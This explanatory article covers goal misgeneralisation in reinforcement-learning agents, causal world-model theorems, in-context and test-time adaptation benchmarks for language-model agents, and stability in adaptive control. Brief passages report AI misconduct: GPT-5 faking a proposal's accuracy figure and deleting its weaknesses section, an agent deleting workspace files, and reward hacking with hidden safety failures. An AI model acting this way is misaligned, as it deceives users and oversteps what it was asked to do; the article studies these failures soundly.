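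The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing reward, ending up with far less than a policy that moves at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of capability, and the agent lost much less reward.

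The agent received its past rewards as part of its observations, so it had the information to notice that the partner was wrong. But the partners in training had always been right, and the agent had never been rewarded for checking. Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of partners as a possible remedy.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure that works for any agent whose environment the tester can change:

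1. Name the candidate goals. For CoinRun, these are reaching the coin, moving right and reaching the wall. Anything that stayed fixed during training may hide another.
2. Check that the skill survives. Run the agent in new environments where the candidate goals still agree. If it fails there too, the problem is probably capability.
3. Build environments where the goals disagree. Each pair needs its own test, as with the coin in the middle of the level and the permeable wall.
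4. Count how often the behaviour serves each goal, and compare with the rate expected by accident.
5. Repeat with several training seeds, because another seed may produce an agent with another goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows why steps 2 and 4 need separate measurements. Its researchers scored agents on both the true goal and a proxy goal that they never used in training. A low score on the true goal with a high score on the proxy suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal, while low scores on both suggest that it lost skill.

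Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the distinction automatically. They compared how likely a path is for an agent heading towards some goal with how likely it is for a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger.

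The tester should also run the agent for longer than its training episodes. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes met monsters almost constantly during training. In 200-step tests, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. The agents' own success had created this new situation, without any change to the game. Training with 100-step episodes removed the problem.

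It would take less work to predict the learned goal from the training itself. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 out-of-distribution environments.

### Copying the wrong cue

Agents that learn by imitation can go wrong in a similar way. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causal confusion as attention to features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them. For example, suppose a program learns to drive from recordings that include the driver's previous action. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the program can predict the recordings very well by repeating the previous action. On the road, it repeats its own previous action,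 and once it has stopped it may never start again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

The program's error on recorded data is low, so the fault appears only when the program acts. The fault may then look like a loss of skill, although a misleading cue causes it. The method in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) learns policies for the different possible sets of causes, then finds the right one by acting in the environment. The number of sets doubles with each feature, so ten features give 1,024. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the system's starting state to find which features can safely be hidden from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems.

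### Why robust agents need a causal model

An agent that did well under every change to its environment could not be relying on correlations alone. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability distribution of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike correlations alone, it predicts what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

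Regret here is the shortfall from the best achievable expected reward. Let σ be a shift, π_σ the agent's policy under it and π*_σ the best policy. If

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ for every σ in a sufficiently wide set,

then the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward U. With δ = 0 the model is exact. For small δ the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

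The theorem has several assumptions:

- The shifts include every change that resets variables without regard to the others, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent's decision does not influence the reward through the environment. This fits diagnosing a patient but not steering a robot.
- At least some shifts change which decision is best.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the model includes all common causes.
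- The reward function is known.

The result also excludes a few finely balanced environments, in which a variable can change without affecting expected reward.

The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0. An experimenter forces the air pressure to be low, and the chance of rain is then p. With probability q, the experimenter also forces the weather to be dry. Carrying the umbrella is now worth

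(1 − q)(2p − 1) − q.

The best decision changes when this equals zero, at q = 1 − 1/(2p). If the agent stops carrying the umbrella at q = 0.375, p must be 0.8, so the experimenter has learned the chance of rain at low pressure from the agent's decisions alone. If forcing the pressure high moves the switching point, pressure influences rain. The same test can show that a barometer's needle does not influence rain, however closely the two are correlated, because forcing the needle up or down leaves the switching point unchanged. An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late, which is why its model is only approximate.

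The theorem does not show which goal an agent has. It takes the reward function as given and assumes that the agent performs well on it, but the CoinRun agent no longer did so once the coin had moved. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any reward that depends on the same variables, so the same model would serve an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the wall. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of the environment can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

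### World models in general agents

A related theorem covers agents that act over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives different goals in one environment, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment is finite, fully visible and has fixed rules, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always acts the same way in the same situation. The agent has to achieve every goal of up to n successive parts with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

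√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals with 101 parts and 0.024 for goals with 1,001. The proof again uses the agent's choices. For example, an experimenter could ask a robot to choose between opening a sticky door at most 40 times in 100 attempts and opening it more than 40 times. By varying that number and finding where the robot's preference changes, the experimenter can infer how often the robot expects the door to open.

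Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Other agents may also lack knowledge of rare events, because such events have little effect on their success. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

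The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in a fixed environment, while the 2024 theorem concerns a fixed goal in changed environments. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove two of the restrictions on the 2025 result. A follow-up listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) aims to remove the 2024 theorem's assumption about decisions that influence the environment.

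These results are consistent with the low quiz scores in Task2Quiz. Liu and colleagues set a limited number of tasks, and succeeding on those is a much weaker condition than succeeding on every long goal. Richens and colleagues also show only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They too must know the agent's goal to recover its model.

### Language-model agents

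Shah and colleagues found an early case that resembles the moved coin. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of working out sums, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked what 6 was. Every example had included at least one question and ended in success.

Recent studies mostly state the goal in the prompt and look for behaviour that serves a different one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used grid worlds with keys and doors. The agent reliably fetched a key when it needed one, but keys still influenced its behaviour after the researchers had removed the door. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in agents that collected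 every key even when half of them were useless. The cause is clearer in that case, because those agents had been trained where keys were scarce.

*Technical Report* (2025) studied goal drift in agents that traded stocks under conflicting goals, such as raising profits and cutting emissions. The longer the agents had spent on a temporary goal, the more their stated goals at the end differed from the original one. The researchers compared these statements with the agents' goal drift scores, which is useful because an agent may describe its goal wrongly.

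Some failures that look similar come from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in text games with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Leading models often earned a high visible reward but failed on safety, and reinforcement learning did not correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The visible reward left out part of what the designers wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation. A tester can often tell the two apart by scoring the agent with the training reward in the new environment. The CoinRun agent scores badly, whereas an agent with a misspecified goal scores well.

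A closer equivalent of CoinRun would be to train a language-model agent on tasks where two goals always coincide, then test it on tasks where they differ. For example, the cheapest flight could always be first in the list during training and last during testing. An agent that books the first flight in the test would have learned to choose by position instead of price.

### Unclear tasks

Some of these agents have arguably made no error, because their training did not specify what to do in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, and nothing in the training indicated that they did. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their coin and maze tasks are under-specified in this way.

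The objection applies to language-model agents too. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as under-specified when it has several possible interpretations and the agent cannot reliably infer which one the user means. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), testers told an agent only to "protect the environment", and it deleted some files in its workspace. It may have taken "environment" to mean the computer's working environment.

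An unclear request does not excuse every action, however. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5, asked to make sure a proposal would be accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed the reported accuracy from 37 to 95 per cent. The request left open how to improve the proposal, but hardly anyone would read it as permission to invent results. Deleting files is also hard to justify when the agent could have asked what the user meant.

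A tester can add the missing detail to the instruction and repeat the task. If the agent then acts correctly, the original instruction was at least part of the problem. If the agent is told to get the coin, can understand that instruction, and still runs past the coin, the missing detail no longer explains its behaviour.

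## Adapting to a new environment while running

A robot that steps onto ice can find out from a few careful steps that the floor is slippery, and change its gait. Adaptation in this sense is inference about an unknown context. The agent holds a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible context c. It takes an action a, observes the result o, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(c) = P(o | c, a) b(c) / Σ_k P(o | k, a) b(k).

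Suppose one of two doors leads out of a room. Door A is the right one with probability 0.6 and door B with probability 0.4. The right door sticks and opens on 80 per cent of attempts, while the wrong door never opens. The agent tries A, and it stays shut. The probability of this is 0.2 if A is right and 1 if B is right, so the agent's belief in A falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or 0.23, and it should try B. If B stays shut too, the agent's belief in A returns to 0.6 and it should go back to A.

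The Bayes-adaptive formulation treats the agent's belief as part of the state, so the best policy accounts for the value of what an action reveals. A careful step on the ice is slower than a normal one, but what it reveals may prevent a fall. Planning over every belief the agent might hold is intractable in all but the simplest problems, so practical methods approximate it.

### Why a visible environment can be partly hidden

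An agent may need a belief about its environment even when it can see everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the map. It may misread unfamiliar maps in new zoos, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of them correctly, looking through the windows would have been better.

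The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot has had too few examples to be sure how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic partially observed Markov decision process ("epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge). Each episode starts by drawing one environment M from P(M|D), the distribution of environments that are consistent with the training data D. The agent sees the state of M but not which M it is in. If the prior assumptions about environments are correct, a policy's expected return at test time is

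J(π) = E_{M∼P(M|D)}[J_M(π)].

In the two-door example, suppose instead that neither door sticks and a picture on the wall indicates the right one. After limited training, the agent can tell from the picture only that door A is right with probability 0.6.

- If it always picks A, it succeeds at once in 60 per cent of rooms and never succeeds in the other 40 per cent.
- If it has no memory and picks A with probability q on every try, it needs 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) tries on average. The best q is √0.6/(√0.6 + √0.4), or about 0.55, which gives 1.98 tries.
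- If it remembers that A failed and switches to B, it needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tries.

Standard reinforcement learning tends to produce the first policy, because the agent learns which door is right in every training room and has no reason to try another. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed this with a task in which an agent guesses the type of clothing in an image and loses a point for each wrong guess until it is right. The trained agent repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. Two altered versions had the same score in training but did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of likely labels.

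This may also explain why drawing actions at random helped Keshari's networks so much on new levels of Miner. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is, and random choices only waste tries in a room with a familiar picture.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, uses disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, with a penalty for straying from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the total is one, which makes it more random where the four disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat standard training on new levels of three Procgen games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of the game Maze, standard training produced a policy that did worse than the random one it started from,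 and LEEP avoided this decline. But LEEP's policy has no memory, so it is more like the agent that needs 1.98 tries than the one that needs 1.4.

### Learning to adapt with a recurrent network

An agent with memory can learn the update rule itself. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the new observation, its last action, the reward and whether the episode has ended. It keeps its hidden state across several episodes in one environment, and the hidden state is cleared before it moves to a different one.

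Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes in an environment, so exploring in the first episode is worthwhile if it improves the later ones. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the hidden state. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand also relied on memory in a hidden state.

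Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They compared it with the Gittins index, an expert-designed method for this problem that uses the true distribution of payout rates. The table shows average total reward.

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
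| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did about as well as the Gittins index, a designed method, until the task became long. The same network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the network could represent the better strategy but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Task length also mattered in small random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, where RL² beat every designed method when it had 10 episodes but not when it had 100.

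Once training is over, this kind of adaptation takes no more computation than running the network, but the agent must first be trained on a large number of environments. Failures typically occur in environments outside the training range. For example, an agent trained only in rooms where exactly one door opens may go on switching between two locked doors forever.

### Learning from stored experience

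A language model can adapt without special training by reading a record of earlier attempts. Ferraz and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using a harness that stores past attempts in full and represents each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the stored attempts with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the prompt. With four examples, the success rate of an untuned Ministral 3-8B rose from 4.5 to 64.2 per cent in ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, where the harness searched again at every step, the rate rose from 10.4 to 35.2 per cent.

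The next table gives Ministral's success rates on the hard task types that Ferraz and colleagues held out of fine-tuning. When the agent had retrieved examples, it had two.

| Agent | ALFWorld, % | ScienceWorld, % |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.4 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, with examples added at test time | 67.2 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt throughout | 88.5 | 42.2 |

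The last agent practised using examples during fine-tuning, which seems to have taught it a skill that carried over to new types of task. The other three models improved similarly in ALFWorld, but Gemma 3-4B did not benefit in ScienceWorld.

These gains depend on having good examples. In the main experiments, the stored attempts came from a rule-based expert and included the hard task types. An agent that had never trained on heating an object could therefore read how an expert had heated one, which is much easier than attempting the task without guidance. The untuned model succeeded on 11.5 per cent of hard ALFWorld tasks when it could retrieve only attempts at easy tasks, compared with 47.0 per cent when it retrieved attempts at hard ones.

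In a more demanding test, the only example the agent had for its second attempt was its own first attempt. All 61 of Ministral's first attempts at hard ALFWorld tasks had failed, yet the version fine-tuned with examples still did substantially better the second time. In ScienceWorld, it performed worse after reading its own attempts.

The computation needed to run the agent grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, since the model has to process all of them. The agent typically fails by retrieving a similar but misleading example. Searching again at every step can make this worse, because the examples that led to an earlier action may disappear from the prompt while the agent is still carrying out its plan.

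### Changing the weights during use

The third mechanism continues training after deployment. After each batch of new experience, the system changes the weights θ by a small step,

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where L measures the error on the new data, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. The lesson then no longer takes up space in the prompt. But the agent needs something to learn from, and a real environment may not supply rewards or correct answers. TT-SI, a method that *Learn2Play Bench* cites, generates training examples from cases where the agent is uncertain. If an agent produces its own answers in this way, it can end up training on its mistakes.

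Updating also takes more computation than running the model, and each user or robot may need separate weights. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, although training a small set of additional weights instead greatly reduces the storage needed. New training can cause forgetting, as it did in some of Xi and colleagues' agents.

When training continues for a long time, the network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model, although the later tasks were no harder. They saw a similar decline in a simulated ant-like robot when the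 floor's friction kept changing.

One cause is that some units stop learning. Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. If training pushes z below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero and its gradient is zero, so it can no longer learn. As this happens to more units, fewer are left to learn the next task. Dohare and colleagues address this by resetting a few of the least useful units at regular intervals.

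| Mechanism | Where the new information is kept | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning | Hidden state | Training on many environments beforehand | The context is unlike any in training, or the task is very long |
| Stored or retrieved experience | Prompt or notes | More text to process at each step | The examples are misleading or out of date |
| Weight updates | Weights | Further training, and possibly separate weights for each use | Old skills disappear, or the network loses plasticity |

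### Do language-model agents improve with practice?

Most current tests of language-model agents keep the model's weights fixed and measure learning through notes and stored records. The research institute Epoch AI built one such test around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models know little about it. The benchmark covers a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours.

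Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that agents barely improved over 10 or 30 plays, even though they could take notes. Their scores stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. One reason was poor tactics against obstacles and hostile creatures, which cause fatigue. Fatigue uses up the player's cards and shortens the day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

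Newer models have improved on that result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now compares agents that play ten times with agents that play only twice. Each agent's score is the better of its last two games, so the difference measures the benefit of the eight practice games. In July this difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one of the settings, and other leading models completed two to three more. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes. An outside audit of the July version had found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

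GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to decide what counts as learning. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), the model scored perfectly in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the game's strategy. But the best human player had also used the card, and no earlier model had worked out how to exploit it fully, so Astra had arguably done what the test required.

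*Learn2Play Bench* uses 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times. Its learning gain is its average score in the last two or three episodes minus its average in the first two or three, on a scale normalised across games. Of 11 models tested in the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, with a gain of 23.0 points. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but had the largest gain, 25.2 points.

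The researchers also compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. The table shows the learning gains.

| What the agent keeps between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier episodes | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Short lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 8.3 | 12.3 |
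| An evolving prompt and program (EvoTest) | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The agents did not improve without memory, so the gains in the other rows very probably come from what they kept. The researchers argue that complete records can be better than summaries. The figures for Kimi K3 support this, but for Opus 5 complete records did about as well as two of the summarising methods. Each agent had only three trials per game, so small differences mean little.

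Their game logs do show how a summary can cause harm. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, after one combination failed, EvoTest added a rule to the prompt against many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. With the complete record, the agent could have seen that the rule rested on a single failure.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. For comparison, the researchers also ran versions of these games in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode in the fixed versions and by 2.23 in the changing ones. The difference was small for Claude Opus 5, which improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. Some weaker agents remembered the menu position of a successful choice and selected that position again after the menu had changed.

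### When the rules change halfway through

In both tests the rules stay the same, so old evidence remains valid. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules in the middle of an episode without telling the agent. For example, an agent might have to choose one of four levels of response to a security alert, based on several readings. A hidden rule determines which readings matter and in which direction. Between batches of cases, the agent can invent its own cases and see how well each response would do. At some point, the benchmark replaces one of the readings in the rule with another and reverses the effect of a third.

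The benchmark has 256 such episodes. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than random choices, and 100 means its choices were perfect. The last column measures how accurately the agent identified what had changed, also out of 100.

| Model | Score | Different test cases per episode | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
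| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The six models that had learned something before the change scored an average of 26.9 points lower in the first batch after it. By the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36 per cent of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, agents described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. They were more likely to miss a reversed effect than a replaced reading.

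Requiring agents to run a minimum number of tests raised the average from 34 to 54 per episode but lowered the average score by 2 points. Letting agents keep the cases they had already handled, which the standard version removes from the prompt, raised the score by 9.4 points on average. Many agents could therefore use good evidence but were poor at choosing tests that would supply it. Qwen3.8-27B, however, scored lower with the additional evidence and cut back its own testing more than any other model, so it may have relied on cases from before the change.

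### How quickly to forget

An agent that trusts all its old evidence reacts slowly to a change, and one that discards evidence too readily has to keep relearning what it already knew. A forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. If x_i is 1 when an action worked on attempt i and 0 when it failed, the estimated success rate after t attempts is

p_t = Σ_i λ^{t−i} x_i / Σ_i λ^{t−i}.

The agent gives the latest result a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. With λ = 1, old results count as much as new ones. Engineers use the same idea in adaptive control to track a machine whose properties drift.

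Suppose a button has worked 100 times in a row and then stops working. With λ = 1, the estimate does not fall below one half until the button has failed more than 100 times. With λ = 0.9, seven failures are enough. But the lower λ makes the estimate less accurate when nothing has changed. If a button's success rate stays at 80 per cent, the estimate with λ = 0.9 is typically off by about 9 percentage points, however long the agent has used the button. With λ = 0.99 this error is about 3 points, but the agent reacts more slowly.

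The agent can avoid some of this compromise by treating "the rule has changed" as another possible context. Suppose a button normally works 95 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has just stopped working for good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has stopped working rises to 17 per cent after one failure, 80 per cent after two in a row and 99 per cent after three. The agent therefore has reason to press the button again after one failure, and to stop relying on its old record after three.

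Repeating an old test helps an agent notice changes because it can compare the new result with the earlier one. In AdaExploreBench, agents tended to identify changes better in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier tests, but they still had to interpret the results correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 16 tests per episode and Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 10, but Gemini identified more of the changes.

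When one rule changes, an agent should keep what it knows about the others. If an airline moves the payment button on its website, for example, the agent should discard the button's old position but keep what it knows about the fare rules. This is easier if each of the agent's notes records the attempts it was based on, because the agent can then repeat those attempts and correct only the notes that no longer hold.

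## Keeping physical control stable when the system changes

An agent that adapts during use can adapt in the wrong direction. In a text game it loses a few points, but a machine may fall over or shake itself apart. Control engineers therefore try to prove that a machine will return to its target, and they have methods for this that most learned policies lack. A system with one variable shows how these methods work.

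### Feedback and Lyapunov stability

Let x be the distance of a much simplified drone from its set height, and let u be the controller's action. At each step,

x_next = 1.1x + bu,

so the error grows by 10 per cent if the controller does nothing. The number b is the effect of one unit of action, and it may change when the drone drops a load or its battery runs down. The controller measures x and applies u = −0.9x. Choosing the action from the measured error is feedback, and 0.9 is the gain. Together, the two equations give

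x_next = (1.1 − 0.9b)x.

With b = 1, each step multiplies the error by 0.2, so 1 metre becomes 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. With b = 2.5, the factor is −1.15, so the drone overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, and 1 metre becomes −1.15, then 1.32, then −1.52.

Measuring the error at every step also protects against an unusual start. If b = 1 and the drone starts 1 metre off, its first three actions are −0.9, −0.18 and −0.036. A drone that started 1.5 metres off and replayed these actions without measuring anything would still be 0.67 metres off after three steps, and the error would then grow by about 10 per cent a step. With feedback, the error after three steps is 0.012 metres.

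The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the standard method for proving stability in 1892. The engineer looks for a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If V always falls towards zero, the system must approach the target. Here V = x² works, because

V_next = (1.1 − 0.9b)²V,

which is less than V whenever b lies between about 0.11 and 2.33. For a machine with dozens of variables, a suitable V is much harder to find, but it spares the engineer from calculating the path from every possible start.

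If wind adds up to d metres to the error at each step, the drone cannot settle exactly at its target, but with b = 1 it ends up within d/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25d metres of it.

### Fixing the gain or estimating as the system runs

Suppose the engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 2.5. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes robust control as the study of how well a controller tolerates such uncertainty. In its simplest form, robust control uses one fixed gain for the whole range. Any gain between 0.2 and 0.84 keeps this drone stable. The best gain for the worst case is about 0.73, which gives a factor of 0.73 when b is 0.5 and −0.73 when b is 2.5.

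This protection makes the drone slower to correct its error. With a factor of 0.73, it may need 15 steps to bring the error below 1 per cent of its starting value, compared with three steps for a factor of 0.2. If the largest possible b is at least 21 times the smallest, no single gain is stable across the whole range.

Adaptive control estimates b as the system runs. In the unstable case, the drone started at 1, applied −0.9 and ended at −1.15. If there is no noise, this single step reveals b:

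b = (−1.15 − 1.1 × 1)/(−0.9) = 2.5.

The controller can then reset its gain to 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, which restores the factor of 0.2. It loses one step and afterwards corrects errors much faster than the robust controller.

Adjusting the gain to an estimate of b can also do worse than keeping it fixed. If b alternates between 0.5 and 2.5, an estimate from the previous step is always wrong, and the control error grows about threefold every two steps. The fixed gain of 0.73 stays stable because it reduces V at every step, whichever value b takes.

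Noise causes a different problem near the target, where actions are small. Suppose b is 2.5, the error is 0.01 and the controller applies −0.009. A gust then adds 0.02 to the error. If the controller attributes the whole movement to its own action, it will estimate b as 0.28 and raise the gain to 3.24, which multiplies the error by −7 at the next step. Practical adaptive controllers avoid this by averaging over many steps, but they can still fail through a more gradual version of the same mistake.

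### When adaptation causes the instability

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the ideal case assumes that the designer knows the delay between action and response, an upper limit on the complexity of the dynamics, and whether a positive action moves the output up or down. Real machines also have unmodelled dynamics, which are behaviours that the design model omits, such as the bending of an arm or the lag of a motor.

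Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what such omissions can do. Their design model was dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output. The simulated machine had an extra, fast component between the action and the output. The controller applied

u = k_y y + k_r r,

where r is the commanded output, and adjusted the two gains to make the machine behave like a chosen reference model.

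With a constant command, the output settles at the right value whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The (k_y, k_r) pairs (−1, 1.5) and (−10, 10.5) both work, so the steady output cannot be used to tell which is better. The loop is stable for every k_y below 0.5 in the design model, but it becomes unstable below about −17 when the fast component is included.

Rohrs and colleagues set a constant command of 2 and disturbed the output with an oscillation between −0.5 and 0.5. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but k_y drifted until the system became unstable. Someone watching only the output would have had little warning.

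The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the gains. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by the signal that the gain acts on. A disturbance enters both, and the product of two signals that oscillate together usually has a nonzero average (the average of sin²t, for example, is one half). The controller adds up these products over time, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. Halving the disturbance makes the system take four times as long to become unstable, but does not prevent the instability.

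A rapidly changing command caused instability in another way. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives when it reinforces the error. When the command changed at 8 radians per second, the lag was shorter and the simulation showed no instability.

The 1983 report concluded that these algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened this conclusion, accepting the algorithms where something else can guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

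In a commentary printed with that version, Karl Johan Åström argued that the real cause of the trouble was poor data. The controller was adjusting two gains, but a constant command carries only enough information to determine one. He suggested monitoring whether the signals are informative and, if they are not, adding small test movements or switching adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but warned that the signals must be strong at low frequencies and that even then the system may tolerate only a very small modelling error.

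### Putting limits on adaptation

Another remedy is to limit how far the gains can move. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) used a projection algorithm, which stops an estimate at the edge of a permitted range. In Rohrs's example, a limit of −10 on k_y would halt the drift well before −17. Hussain and colleagues proved that, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's, all signals in a one-variable system stay bounded for any command. They describe most earlier fixes as qualitative or valid only locally. Their own proof guarantees that the error is bounded, but not that it is small.

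Recent proofs cover more complicated systems but still need a limit on what the model leaves out. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unmodelled term η_t of size

|η_t| ≤ δ(1 + ‖Y_t‖ + ‖U_t‖),

where Y_t and U_t hold recent outputs and actions. The stability result holds only if δ is at most some threshold δ₀. The drone shows why there must be a threshold. With a factor of 0.2, an unmodelled effect of up to δ|x| leaves the next error at no more than (0.2 + δ)|x|, so the error is certain to shrink only if δ is below 0.8. With the robust controller's worst factor of 0.73, δ must be below 0.27.

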